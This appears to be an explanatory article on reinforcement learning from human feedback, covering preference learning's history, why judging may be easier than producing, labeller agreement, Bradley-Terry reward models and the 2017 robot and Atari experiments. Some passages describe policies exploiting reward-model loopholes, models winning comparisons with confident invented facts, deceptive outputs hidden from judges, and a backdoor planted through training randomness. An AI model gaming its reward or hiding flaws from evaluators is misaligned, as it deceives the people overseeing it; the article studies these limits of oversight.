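# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and tasks people cannot demonstrate

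## Learning from examples and learning from judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and developers now apply it to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

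The older way to teach a model a task is to give it examples of the task done well. But a person can prefer one poem to another without being able to write either, so RLHF might let people teach a model things they cannot do themselves. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) argues that reinforcement learning trains models to give responses people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate the helpful behaviour. He likens this to the techniques that made programs superhuman at the board game Go. He adds that people have taught models some simple tasks which the models then do more accurately than the people, and cites work on summarising text. Bowman gives this kind of training as one of two reasons why language models can outperform people. The other is that models train on far more text than any person sees.

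### The basic terms

Suppose an office buys a coffee machine with adjustable grind, dose, water temperature and brewing time. Nobody in the office knows how to set it, but everyone can taste. (The example has a real ancestor. Sebag (2015), in *Programmation*, the slides of a talk on the history of programming, lists a 1996 project on optimising the taste of coffee among the early cases of people steering a computer by their reactions.)

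The machine's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its settings. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. With these beans, it might assign 70% to a fine grind and 30% to a coarse one. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

A *reward* is a number that represents how good an output or action is. *Reinforcement learning* is trial and error guided by rewards. The machine brews a cup and receives a reward, but it isn't given the right settings. The training procedure then makes settings that led to high rewards more probable and those that led to low rewards less probable.

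In Go, the rules determine who won, so they can supply the reward. Most tasks people want done have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula will often score well without doing what people wanted.

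Language models also go through *pretraining*, which Bowman compares to autocomplete. The network predicts each next word in human-written text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts it to make the actual word more probable. The coffee machine's equivalent would be to study the brewing logs of every café in the country, good and bad. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal, but when given an instruction, it tends to continue the text instead of carrying out the instruction.

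*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of *demonstrations*, which are examples of a person doing the task. For example, an office could hire a barista, record her coffee machine settings for a month and train the machine to reproduce them. For language models, developers pay people known as *labellers* to write demonstrations. Labellers also make *comparisons*, in which they judge which of two outputs is better.

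### What imitation passes on

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation. They raise the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, so the model learns the demonstrator's bad habits along with the skill. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the problem for text. Imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration in the data, including poor ones. And imitation is only possible if someone can demonstrate the task.

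Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, hold that a model trained this way cannot go beyond its data "except by removing unsystematic errors". Removing such errors can make a model better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500.

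The gain came from how the models chose their moves. A model that plays each move exactly as often as the players it learned from can expect only their average result, so it cannot beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised setting. But lowering a model's *temperature* setting far enough makes it pick its most probable option nearly every time. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six bad moves, 10% each. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature it almost always finds it, as if the players had taken a majority vote, because each bad move is less common than the best one.

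Low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote, so it cannot correct an error that most of the players share. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 also failed to outplay them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less varied games. An imitator can sometimes outplay its teachers by drawing on skill already spread among them, but this is a lesser ability than finding a move that none of them would consider.

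*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations less literally. It infers a reward that would explain what an expert did, then trains a policy on that reward. From the barista's settings, it might infer that she cares about bitterness and hardly at all about speed. In principle, a machine could pursue that goal better than she does. But the method still needs the barista, and it usually assumes she is right. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) point out in *APRIL* that the expert's own run ranks by construction above every policy the learner produces.

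### Who can do the task and who can judge it

People may be unable to demonstrate a task for quite different reasons, and the reason affects how far anyone should trust their judgement.

People cannot demonstrate some tasks because they have the wrong kind of body. Nobody can show a one-legged simulated robot how to move, since nobody has that body or controls their own by setting forces at its joints. But anyone can recognise a backflip, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that about 900 human judgements were enough to teach one to a simulated robot.

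Sometimes people cannot demonstrate a task because they lack the skill. Most people can hold a pen and know enough words for a good poem, but still cannot write one. Their judgements are less reliable in such cases, because people often acquire taste together with skill, and someone who writes bad poems may also prefer them.

Other tasks take too long to demonstrate. An economist could write a 100-page review of whether quantitative easing works (an example from Irving and colleagues), but no developer will pay for thousands of them. Judging such a review takes less time than writing one, but a careful reader still needs days, and longer to check the sources. Success with backflips is therefore weak evidence about poems or long reports.

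Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what people can do with them, which gives three groups:

- **Tasks people can do and judge**, such as saying what is in a picture or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block. Imitation can in principle be enough.
- **Tasks people can judge but not do**, such as the backflip. Here comparisons offer something that demonstrations cannot.
- **Tasks people can neither do nor judge without help.** The behaviour may be too hard to follow, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find.

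The same object can fall into two of these groups, depending on the question. People in the office can judge which of two cups tastes better. They can't judge by tasting which would be healthier to drink every day for twenty years, but they will still pick one if they have to. Both questions produce data that look the same, so a model trained on them can't distinguish the two cases.

To help people judge tasks they cannot judge unaided, Irving and colleagues propose a debate between two AI systems that try to expose each other's errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that choosing a task for experiments on this kind of help is difficult because RLHF already solves simple tasks quite well, while training never gets started on tasks that are too complex for current systems.

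### Preference learning before 2017

The idea of teaching by judgement came out of robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were interested in swarms, large numbers of small, unreliable robots that work towards a shared goal. A person can hardly act out the part of one robot in a swarm, and she usually knows only what the swarm should accomplish, not what the single robot should do. So Akrour and colleagues asked the expert to rank behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The robot ran a candidate policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the program fitted an estimate of policy quality to her rankings, which it used to search for the next candidate. They tried this on one robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements.

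The method is practical only if the expert does not have to rank thousands of runs. In *APRIL*, the same researchers had the program choose which policy to show next by how useful the expert's answer would be, and found that a couple of dozen rankings produced a competent policy on two test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with short clips, arguing that clips are easier to compare. They wrote that an expert may recognise behaviour that is difficult to demonstrate, but their experiments did not test this on people. Their "expert" was a program that compared the clips with a near-optimal policy it already had, so it could have demonstrated the task.

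In *Programming by Feedback*, the Paris group of Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) orders these methods by the expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every situation requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the machine's attempt, and ranking two attempts. The group also notes that ranking is hard at the start, when every attempt is so bad that the expert sees no reason to prefer one, and near the end, when the attempts are all so good that she easily gets the order wrong. The second difficulty matters for surpassing human skill, because the judge then has to tell two very good outputs apart.

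Christiano and colleagues, working at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, took up this line of work in 2017. Their first listed aim was to solve tasks "for which we can only *recognize* the desired behavior". They acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as that of Akrour's group and presented scale as their advance. The earlier systems had about four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-written features. The new ones included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-written features. Contractors, given a task description of a sentence or two, compared clips of one to two seconds. Using such short clips, Christiano's group collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had used, with less than ten times the human effort.

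### RLHF in three steps

The usual description of the method for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

1. Labellers write demonstrations, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them.
2. Labellers compare outputs of the resulting model. The developers train a *reward model* on the comparisons, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer and expresses the prediction as a score.
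3. The developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

In the office, the barista first adjusts the machine until its coffee is drinkable. The staff then taste pairs of cups, and a program learns to predict their verdicts from the settings. Finally, the machine tries thousands of settings, and the program scores them in place of the staff. The program is needed because, as Christiano and colleagues note, reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score. The developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model.

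Bowman's phrase "without requiring humans to demonstrate" is accurate for the comparisons and the reinforcement learning, but language models learn from demonstrations first. In the 2017 experiments, the programs learned their goals from comparisons alone. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned a language model on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, and Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Both groups' models had also been pretrained on an enormous supply of competent human writing. People had therefore demonstrated helpful behaviour to these models many times, at whatever level they could manage. The claim still open to test is that comparisons and reinforcement learning can take a model past the people who wrote its examples.

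## Why judging a result can be easier than producing it

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 could try each prime number in turn, starting from 2, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt. Anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous with bigger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, while finding one is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

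The *generation-verification gap* is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. RLHF relies on this gap. If labellers were no better at recognising good work than at producing it, developers would have much less reason to collect comparisons in addition to demonstrations.

Computer science has an exact version of this idea. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that computers cannot solve some of these problems quickly in this sense, though nobody has proved it.

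Anyone who checks a puzzle's answer by multiplying gets the same result, but no procedure can determine whether a poem or summary is right or wrong. The same is true of many ordinary choices. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers shopping for a refrigerator. He has no idea how to write a formula that is true only for the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. One commenter on the essay replies that the difficulty is unrelated to computing power, because nobody has turned the choice into a mathematical problem. Theorems about NP therefore can't show that people judge poems well, which depends on facts about people.

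### Why people might choose better than they write

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2024) gives the example of a poem about paperclips. An average labeller would struggle to write a good one as a demonstration, but could pick out a good-looking one from a few candidates. This is his favourite explanation of why RLHF helps at all, though he offers it as an intuition, without measurements. The rest of his post criticises RLHF, partly because labellers reward what looks good to them, which may differ from what is good. That criticism also applies to the poem.

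Judging a result can plausibly be easier than producing it. A poet, for example, has to come up with an idea and find words that fit it in every line, while a reader only has to notice whether the lines are good. When a model generates the candidates, it does the searching, and the labeller only has to choose among them.

A labeller can help improve a model without choosing reliably. Suppose half of the model's poems are good, and she sees two at random. Both will be good a quarter of the time, and both bad a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, one will be good and one bad. If she picks the good poem from 72% of these mixed pairs, then 61% of all the poems she picks will be good, up from 50%. Making the chosen poems more probable therefore improves the model.

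Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games, argues more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. For example, football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

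He also estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of all papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them, because both would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right. Leike claims only that judging is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into the conference.

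Another problem with arguing from everyday examples is that they are skewed toward activities outsiders can judge. People tend to watch sports they can follow and pay for work they can assess. Other activities attract fewer spectators and customers, so they seldom come to mind when someone looks for examples.

### Flaws the judge does not look for

Some things are easier to make than to judge. Anyone can write their own signature in a second, but deciding whether a signature is genuine is difficult. Leike himself gives this example, along with food supplements. Testing a supplement takes expensive laboratory equipment that buyers don't have, and the market often fills with products that lack the advertised ingredients.

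Mathematics also has cases where judging a result is harder than producing it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This doesn't conflict with the belief that some NP problems are harder to solve than to check, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

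In practice, someone who wants a program that stops can avoid the difficulty by sending back any program she can't follow. One commenter on Wentworth's essay says that good code reviewers do something similar, asking for an explanation or a simpler version when code is too hard to read. The danger is that a reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something, which the commenter expects to be rare with a good reviewer.

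Wentworth expects unnoticed flaws to be normal. He describes looking at the things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed, which made his life worse and which he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't know what to pay attention to, so the flaw didn't affect what he bought, and the manufacturer had no incentive to remove it.

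Training on comparisons tends to remove the faults that labellers notice, but it does not penalise the others. For example, if labellers dislike hesitant answers and rarely look up facts, a model can win comparisons by confidently stating an invented fact.

Seeing how things turn out doesn't always make work easier to judge. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their parts correctly. If the product launches and fails, the person who built a backup part still can't tell whether his own work was at fault, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project. Similarly, he says, a reader of a medical paper can look for clumsily faked data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is correct.

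These examples show that judging can be hard, but producing can be even harder. A shopper who buys a mediocre refrigerator still does far better than she would by building one. Another commenter observes that buyers have only a tiny fraction of the resources needed to discover every possible improvement, and that a purchase succeeds if it makes the buyer's life better.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. To improve on demonstrations, RLHF needs labellers who are better at choosing between answers than at writing them, which is a fairly easy requirement to meet. Anyone who intends to rely on a model's work needs labellers who catch the flaws that matter, and Wentworth's argument is a reason to doubt that they do. He says his view is testable, but that testing it would require investigating many different products in depth.

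Another possible answer to Wentworth is to help the judge. Finding a bug in a program may take hours, but confirming one someone else has pointed out is usually much quicker. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes an experiment on this at OpenAI. Researchers trained a model to point out flaws in code, then asked people to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running the code or writing tests. People who had the model's criticisms did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike calls the result a "resounding 'maybe'" and adds that people are not very good at this task.

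### What makes judging easier

The examples so far suggest that one condition for judging to be easier than producing is that quality shows in the output. A backflip is good if it looks good. But a pill looks the same whether or not it contains the ingredient on the label, and whether a signature is genuine depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the ink.

Even when all the evidence is available, the judge needs enough time to examine it, and sometimes tools. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that writing the code behind a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, while checking whether the site works is quick. But this check requires a running website and covers only what a visitor can see, which doesn't include whether the site stores passwords safely. Leike leaves open whether judging code is easier than writing it when the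 judge can't run the code. If the code might contain a deliberately hidden flaw, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

Training can also make answers harder to check. In his talk, Leike describes a study with grade-school maths problems where people had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution was right. The researchers trained the model only to get correct answers, with no reward for solutions a person could follow, and people became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on.

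The last condition is that nobody has deliberately hidden flaws from the judge. A careful reader will find some honest mistakes because they can turn up anywhere, but someone trying to deceive will hide flaws where the reader is unlikely to look. Leike acknowledges that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a secret weakness in it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the training code.

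Stiennon and colleagues chose a task that meets these conditions fairly well. Their models summarised Reddit posts, on topics the general public can understand, in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). A labeller can read the post and both summaries in full, so she has what she needs to catch an invented detail. Checking the accuracy of a summary of a 300-page book would be much harder, since she would have to read the book.

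### Why labellers compare instead of scoring

A developer could ask labellers to score every output out of ten, but people use scales differently. Suppose two people taste the same two coffees. One scores them 6 and 8, and the other, who is stricter, scores them 3 and 5. They give each coffee different scores but agree on which is better. Asking people which coffee is better keeps that agreement and removes the differences in strictness. It also protects against one person's standards changing during the week, provided that she tastes both coffees on the same day.

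Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale, but different labellers meant different things by the same number. To identify the high-confidence answers, the researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each labeller, at which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time.

A comparison shows which output a labeller prefers, but not how good either one is. A labeller who prefers one of two terrible summaries gives the same answer as one who prefers one of two excellent ones. For that reason, both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues also collected scores from one to seven when they evaluated finished models.

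A comparison also carries little information. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing between two outputs therefore supplies at most one bit, and less when the choice is predictable. If everyone was already 90% confident which output would win, learning the result adds about 0.47 bits. Stiennon and colleagues published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The record of which summary won each comparison contains at most about 8 kilobytes of information, as much as a few pages of plain text. A modest number of demonstrations takes up more space, though much of it reflects incidental choices of wording.

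Researchers can get more information from each labeller by asking for rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same instruction. Ranking nine responses settles 36 pairs, and the labeller has to read the instruction only once. Picking one of the 362,880 possible orders takes about 18.5 bits. This is less than 36 bits because some comparisons follow from others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, she must also prefer A to C.

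### How far labellers agree

If judging is easier than producing, different judges should at least tend to agree. Two people who answered at random would agree on half of all pairs, and the labellers in both studies agreed clearly more often than that.

| Who agreed with whom | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries from one small model | 77% |
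| Researchers with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries from one small model | 73% |
| Labellers with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries used to train the reward model | 72% |
| Labellers who supplied training data, with each other (Ouyang and colleagues) | Responses to instructions | 72.6% |
| Labellers who supplied none, with each other (Ouyang and colleagues) | Responses to instructions | 77.3% |

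The labellers seem to have become about as good as the researchers at giving the answers the researchers wanted. They appear to agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agree with each other, but the margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance.

Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements, and then wrote instructions. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, labellers had to write down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would have missed.

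Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. It ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning, and even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of those. This fits the point Akrour and colleagues made about robots, that people struggle to rank attempts that are all good.

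An obvious remedy is to let several labellers vote. If each of three labellers is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 37% of cases (0.72³) and exactly two are right in about 44% (3 × 0.72² × 0.28), so the majority is right about 81% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the pairs that enough labellers had judged. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed with them 77%, which is about half the improvement calculated for independent errors.

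One reason is that the calculation assumes the researchers are always right, but they disagreed with each other on about a quarter of pairs. If labellers and researchers are each right 83% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 72% of pairs, which is close to what the study found. A majority of three labellers would be right about 92% of the time, but it would match any one researcher on only about 78% of pairs, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. On these assumptions, the researchers' own mistakes explain most of the shortfall.

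The other reason is that labellers make some of the same mistakes. If all three prefer the longer summary whatever it contains, a vote repeats the error. We can't tell from the study's figures how much each cause contributed. Some pairs may also have no right answer, and on those a vote is no better than a single opinion. If all the disagreement had come from such pairs, voting would not have helped, so the rise to 77% is some evidence that labellers and researchers were responding to the same qualities in the summaries.

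Discussing a comparison worked better than voting on it, and raised agreement between researchers to about 95%. One researcher may have pointed out a flaw that the other had missed, which would fit the idea that flaws are easier to confirm than to find, or may have persuaded the other without identifying a flaw.

Although voting improves accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Three judgements provide more information when spread across three pairs than when combined into a majority verdict on one. If either summary is equally likely to be better, a judgement that is right 72% of the time provides about 0.14 bits, so three judgements on different pairs provide about 0.43 bits. A majority verdict on one pair that is right 77% of the time provides about 0.22 bits. They also found that leaving out low-confidence answers,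 or answers from labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, did not improve the reward model.

With enough comparisons, the reward model can average out labellers' random mistakes, but not a preference they share. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which labellers favoured text copied from the original. The resulting model copied heavily, and the labellers rated its summaries as good while the researchers found them fairly poor. Hiring more labellers with the same taste would have reinforced the reward model's high scores for copied text.

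## Turning comparisons into a reward

Comparisons give developers a list of winners and losers, such as cup 12 beating cup 7 and cup 3 beating cup 12. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every cup the machine brews, including thousands that nobody will taste. To turn comparisons into numbers, developers assume that each output has a hidden score and that people usually choose the output with the higher score. They then train the reward model to produce the scores that best explain people's choices.

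### From scores to predicted choices

The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose cup A scores 2 and cup B scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the formula predicts that people will choose A in 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) of cases, or 73%.

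Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two rewards estimates how likely a person is to choose one output over the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The formulas differ only in their units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

Developers train the reward model on pairs that people have already compared. The lower the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, the larger the penalty it receives. This penalty, called the *cross-entropy loss*, is −ln(p), where p is that probability. It is close to zero for a confident prediction that is right and large for one that is wrong.

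| Difference in reward | Same gap in Elo points | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring output | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 174 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 347 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 521 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 people taste A and B, and 73 prefer A. A reward difference of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69. A difference of 3 gives 0.86, because the loss is high for each of the 27 people who prefer B. A difference of 1 gives 0.58, which is about as low as the loss can go. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the predicted percentages towards the real ones.

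The reward model is a network that calculates a score from the output itself rather than storing a separate score for each cup. When training raises the score of one finely ground cup, the scores of similar cups therefore tend to rise too. This lets the model score cups nobody has tasted, but it can also make those scores wrong.

### What the scores mean

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A reward of 4 therefore doesn't mean an output is good. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. With language models, labellers compare responses to the same instruction, so the comparisons don't determine whether a good recipe should score higher than a good poem.

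The differences between scores measure how reliably people choose one output over another, not how much better it is. If every taster finds A slightly smoother than B, A wins every time, and the formula pushes the two scores apart without limit. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem in video games. A labeller gives the same answer whether the two clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. The model can learn that 100 is much better than 11 only if its training data also includes comparisons that involve the values in between.

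The formula also can give the same scores when people disagree with each other as when they all share a weak preference. If 60% of the staff always prefer bitter coffee and 40% always prefer mild, bitter coffee scores about 0.4 points higher. It would have the same lead if everyone leaned slightly towards bitter. A machine trained to maximise the score will brew bitter coffee for everyone, including the 40% who prefer mild.

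### Slips and rankings

When one output is much better than the other, the formula predicts that people will almost never choose the worse one. But people sometimes press the wrong button or look away, however obvious the answer is. If a labeller accidentally makes a choice that the model gave a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, and training will distort the scores to account for the mistake.

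Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues give the adjusted prediction as 0.9 × P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95% and so limits the loss on any single answer to about 3.0. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption corresponds to mistakes on 5% of the easy pairs. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their own labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs.

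Labellers can also mark a tie or say they can't compare the two clips. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded the pairs that labellers couldn't compare.

The same loss works for rankings. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so nine responses give 36. One mistake in a ranking can make several comparisons wrong. If a labeller misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, eight of the 36 comparisons will be wrong.

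### Robots and Atari games

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model at the same time. The policy acted in a simulation and learned from the reward model's scores. From time to time, the system sent two short clips to a contractor, who took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The reward model trained on these choices, and the policy kept learning from the updated scores.

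The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of those scores. Contractors never had to say which moment had made a clip better. Over many comparisons, the kinds of moments that appeared repeatedly in the clips contractors preferred came to receive higher scores.

Most of the tasks already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to measure its progress. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also stopped telling the program when a life or a game had ended, since even that reveals something about the goal.

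The contractors' instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen". For Hopper, a one-legged robot, "better" meant that its centre moved to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For the Atari games, contractors had to play for five minutes before judging, which is long enough to learn what a game is about but not to become good at it.

These instructions show that the researchers knew exactly what they wanted the program to do. The experiment tested whether comparisons could teach it that goal, and knowing the goal let the researchers measure how well the comparisons worked.

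On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take less than an hour. The researchers also replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons were as useful as the program's on some tasks and as little as half as useful on others.

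With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. People can also give credit to such behaviour through their comparisons. For a robot called Ant, the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their comparisons then worked better than the program's.

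The seven Atari games needed many more comparisons, about 5,500 per game. On BeamRider and Pong, policies trained on 3,300 comparisons from the program came close to matching ordinary training on the score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on the program's comparisons improved a lot but never matched ordinary training. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

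In Qbert, the policy trained on contractors' comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two from that game is confusing to watch. In Enduro, the policy trained on contractors' comparisons beat the one that the same algorithm learned from the real score. A driver pressing buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so a policy trained on the score has almost nothing to learn from, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

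In their announcement, Leike and colleagues call the Enduro result superhuman and write that the method failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout. The paper is milder about Breakout. Each result with human labellers came from a single training run, so some of the differences between games could be luck.

The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

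### Behaviours without a reward

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed:

- **A backflip.** Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.
- **Running on one leg.** A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward while standing on one leg, from 800 comparisons, also in less than an hour.
- **Keeping level with traffic.** In Enduro, the car learned to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

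These examples come closest to the promise of the method, but they are also the least rigorously tested. The researchers made the comparisons themselves instead of using contractors. They had no true reward to measure against, so they judged the results by eye and published videos. Anyone can see from the videos that the robot does a backflip, but not how close it came to the best possible one.

Nobody can perform a backflip in Hopper's body, but people can show what one looks like. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) taught Hopper to backflip from a single video, which in one case was a YouTube clip of a person. People watched fragments of about 0.3 seconds and rated from 1 to 5 how closely the robot's movement resembled the video. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served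 as the reward.

People can match a person's movements to those of a one-legged robot, which a program can't easily do because the two move so differently. A drawback of this matching is that the goal becomes resemblance to one particular video. By comparing flips instead, the judge can prefer one that is better than any she has seen before.

### Why early judgements are not enough

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

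A plausible explanation is that early comparisons contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one, because a beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball. The reward model learns that missing is bad but has little evidence about anything else. As the policy improves, it enters situations that no labeller has judged, and Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model then has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

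Ibarz and colleagues found the same problem in other games. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. This never significantly improved learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policies found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, people could mark down a loophole soon after the policy started using it, and the problem did not last.

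A reward model is therefore valid only for roughly the range of behaviour that people have compared. This matters for attempts to go beyond human skill, because a policy that improves on what people have seen leaves that range. New comparisons extend the range, as long as the labellers can still judge the new behaviour.

Other parts mattered less, or only on some tasks. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained to predict exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Using clips instead of single frames made each comparison much more informative. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

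The researchers had also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it.

### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons convey information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. Getting started can also be hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before anything good happens. A policy acting at random never gets that far, so the labeller sees only failures.

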